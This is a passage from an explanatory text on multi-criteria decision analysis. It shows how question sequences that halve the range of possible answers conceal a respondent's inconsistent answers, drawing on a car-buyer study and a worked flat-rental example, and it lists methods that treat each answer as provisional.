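A less obvious loss is that her answers no longer reveal her mistakes. The two answers about P, Q and R concern different slopes, so no two answers within the range could contradict each other. The same is true of methods that halve a range, because each new question falls inside the range that is still open, and either answer is consistent with all her earlier answers, including any wrong ones.

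The study by Dias and colleagues shows how many errors this could hide. They interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal, who each answered 14 questions. Each question offered three vehicles described by price, range, fuel cost and emissions. Eight people chose a vehicle that was outright worse than another in the same question, and the researchers excluded them. Of the other 120, only 43 (36%) gave answers that an additive value function could reproduce without error.

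Most of the failures were contradictions. The questions followed a fixed design in which some pairs of vehicles appeared more than once, and people often reversed their preference between the two. In the most common case, which involved 15% of respondents, the third vehicle seems to have influenced the choice. These respondents chose a 27,000-euro car over a 24,000-euro one when the third option was much more expensive, but did the opposite when the 27,000-euro car was the most expensive of the three. Only nine people had errors that such contradictions couldn't explain, so the additive model itself was rarely the problem. The researchers could detect the contradictions only because the design repeated pairs, which an efficient sequence of questions would not have done.

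The same study shows that a function that fits a respondent's choices well can still get their ranking wrong. The respondents later answered midvalue and trade-off questions for six typical vehicles and could correct the resulting ranking until they agreed with it. The functions fitted to their earlier choices reproduced this ranking in full for at most five of the 120 respondents. Choosing the function with the largest minimum slope roughly halved the average error, which suggests that much of the error arose because the 14 answers did little to narrow down the function.

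An early mistake does more harm when the options are close in value. If the tenant had got the first FITradeoff choice wrong and answered correctly from then on, the analyst would still have arrived at P, after four choices instead of two. But if P is no longer available, the choice is between Q and R, which are only 5 points apart. Q is better as long as the weight of commuting is less than 0.72 times that of rent, and the true ratio is 0.6. The tenant's first choice shows that the ratio is above 0.5. To test whether it is above 0.75, the analyst then offers her a flat with a 20-minute commute for 2,000 euros or one with a 60-minute commute for about 1,417. She should take the cheaper flat. If she mistakenly takes the closer one, R is better under every value function that remains, so the questioning ends with R chosen although Q is better for her.

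One defence is to treat every answer as provisional. UTA does this with its error terms, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair proposed a method in 2013 that allows a limited number of earlier answers to be wrong. A Bayesian program can lower the probability of functions that conflict with an answer without ruling them out, although Bhattacharjya and Kephart's does rule them out after a yes-or-no question. The simplest defence needs no software: before the tenant signs for R, the analyst shows her Q and R side by side and asks which she would rather live in. If she says Q, he goes back to the choice that eliminated it.
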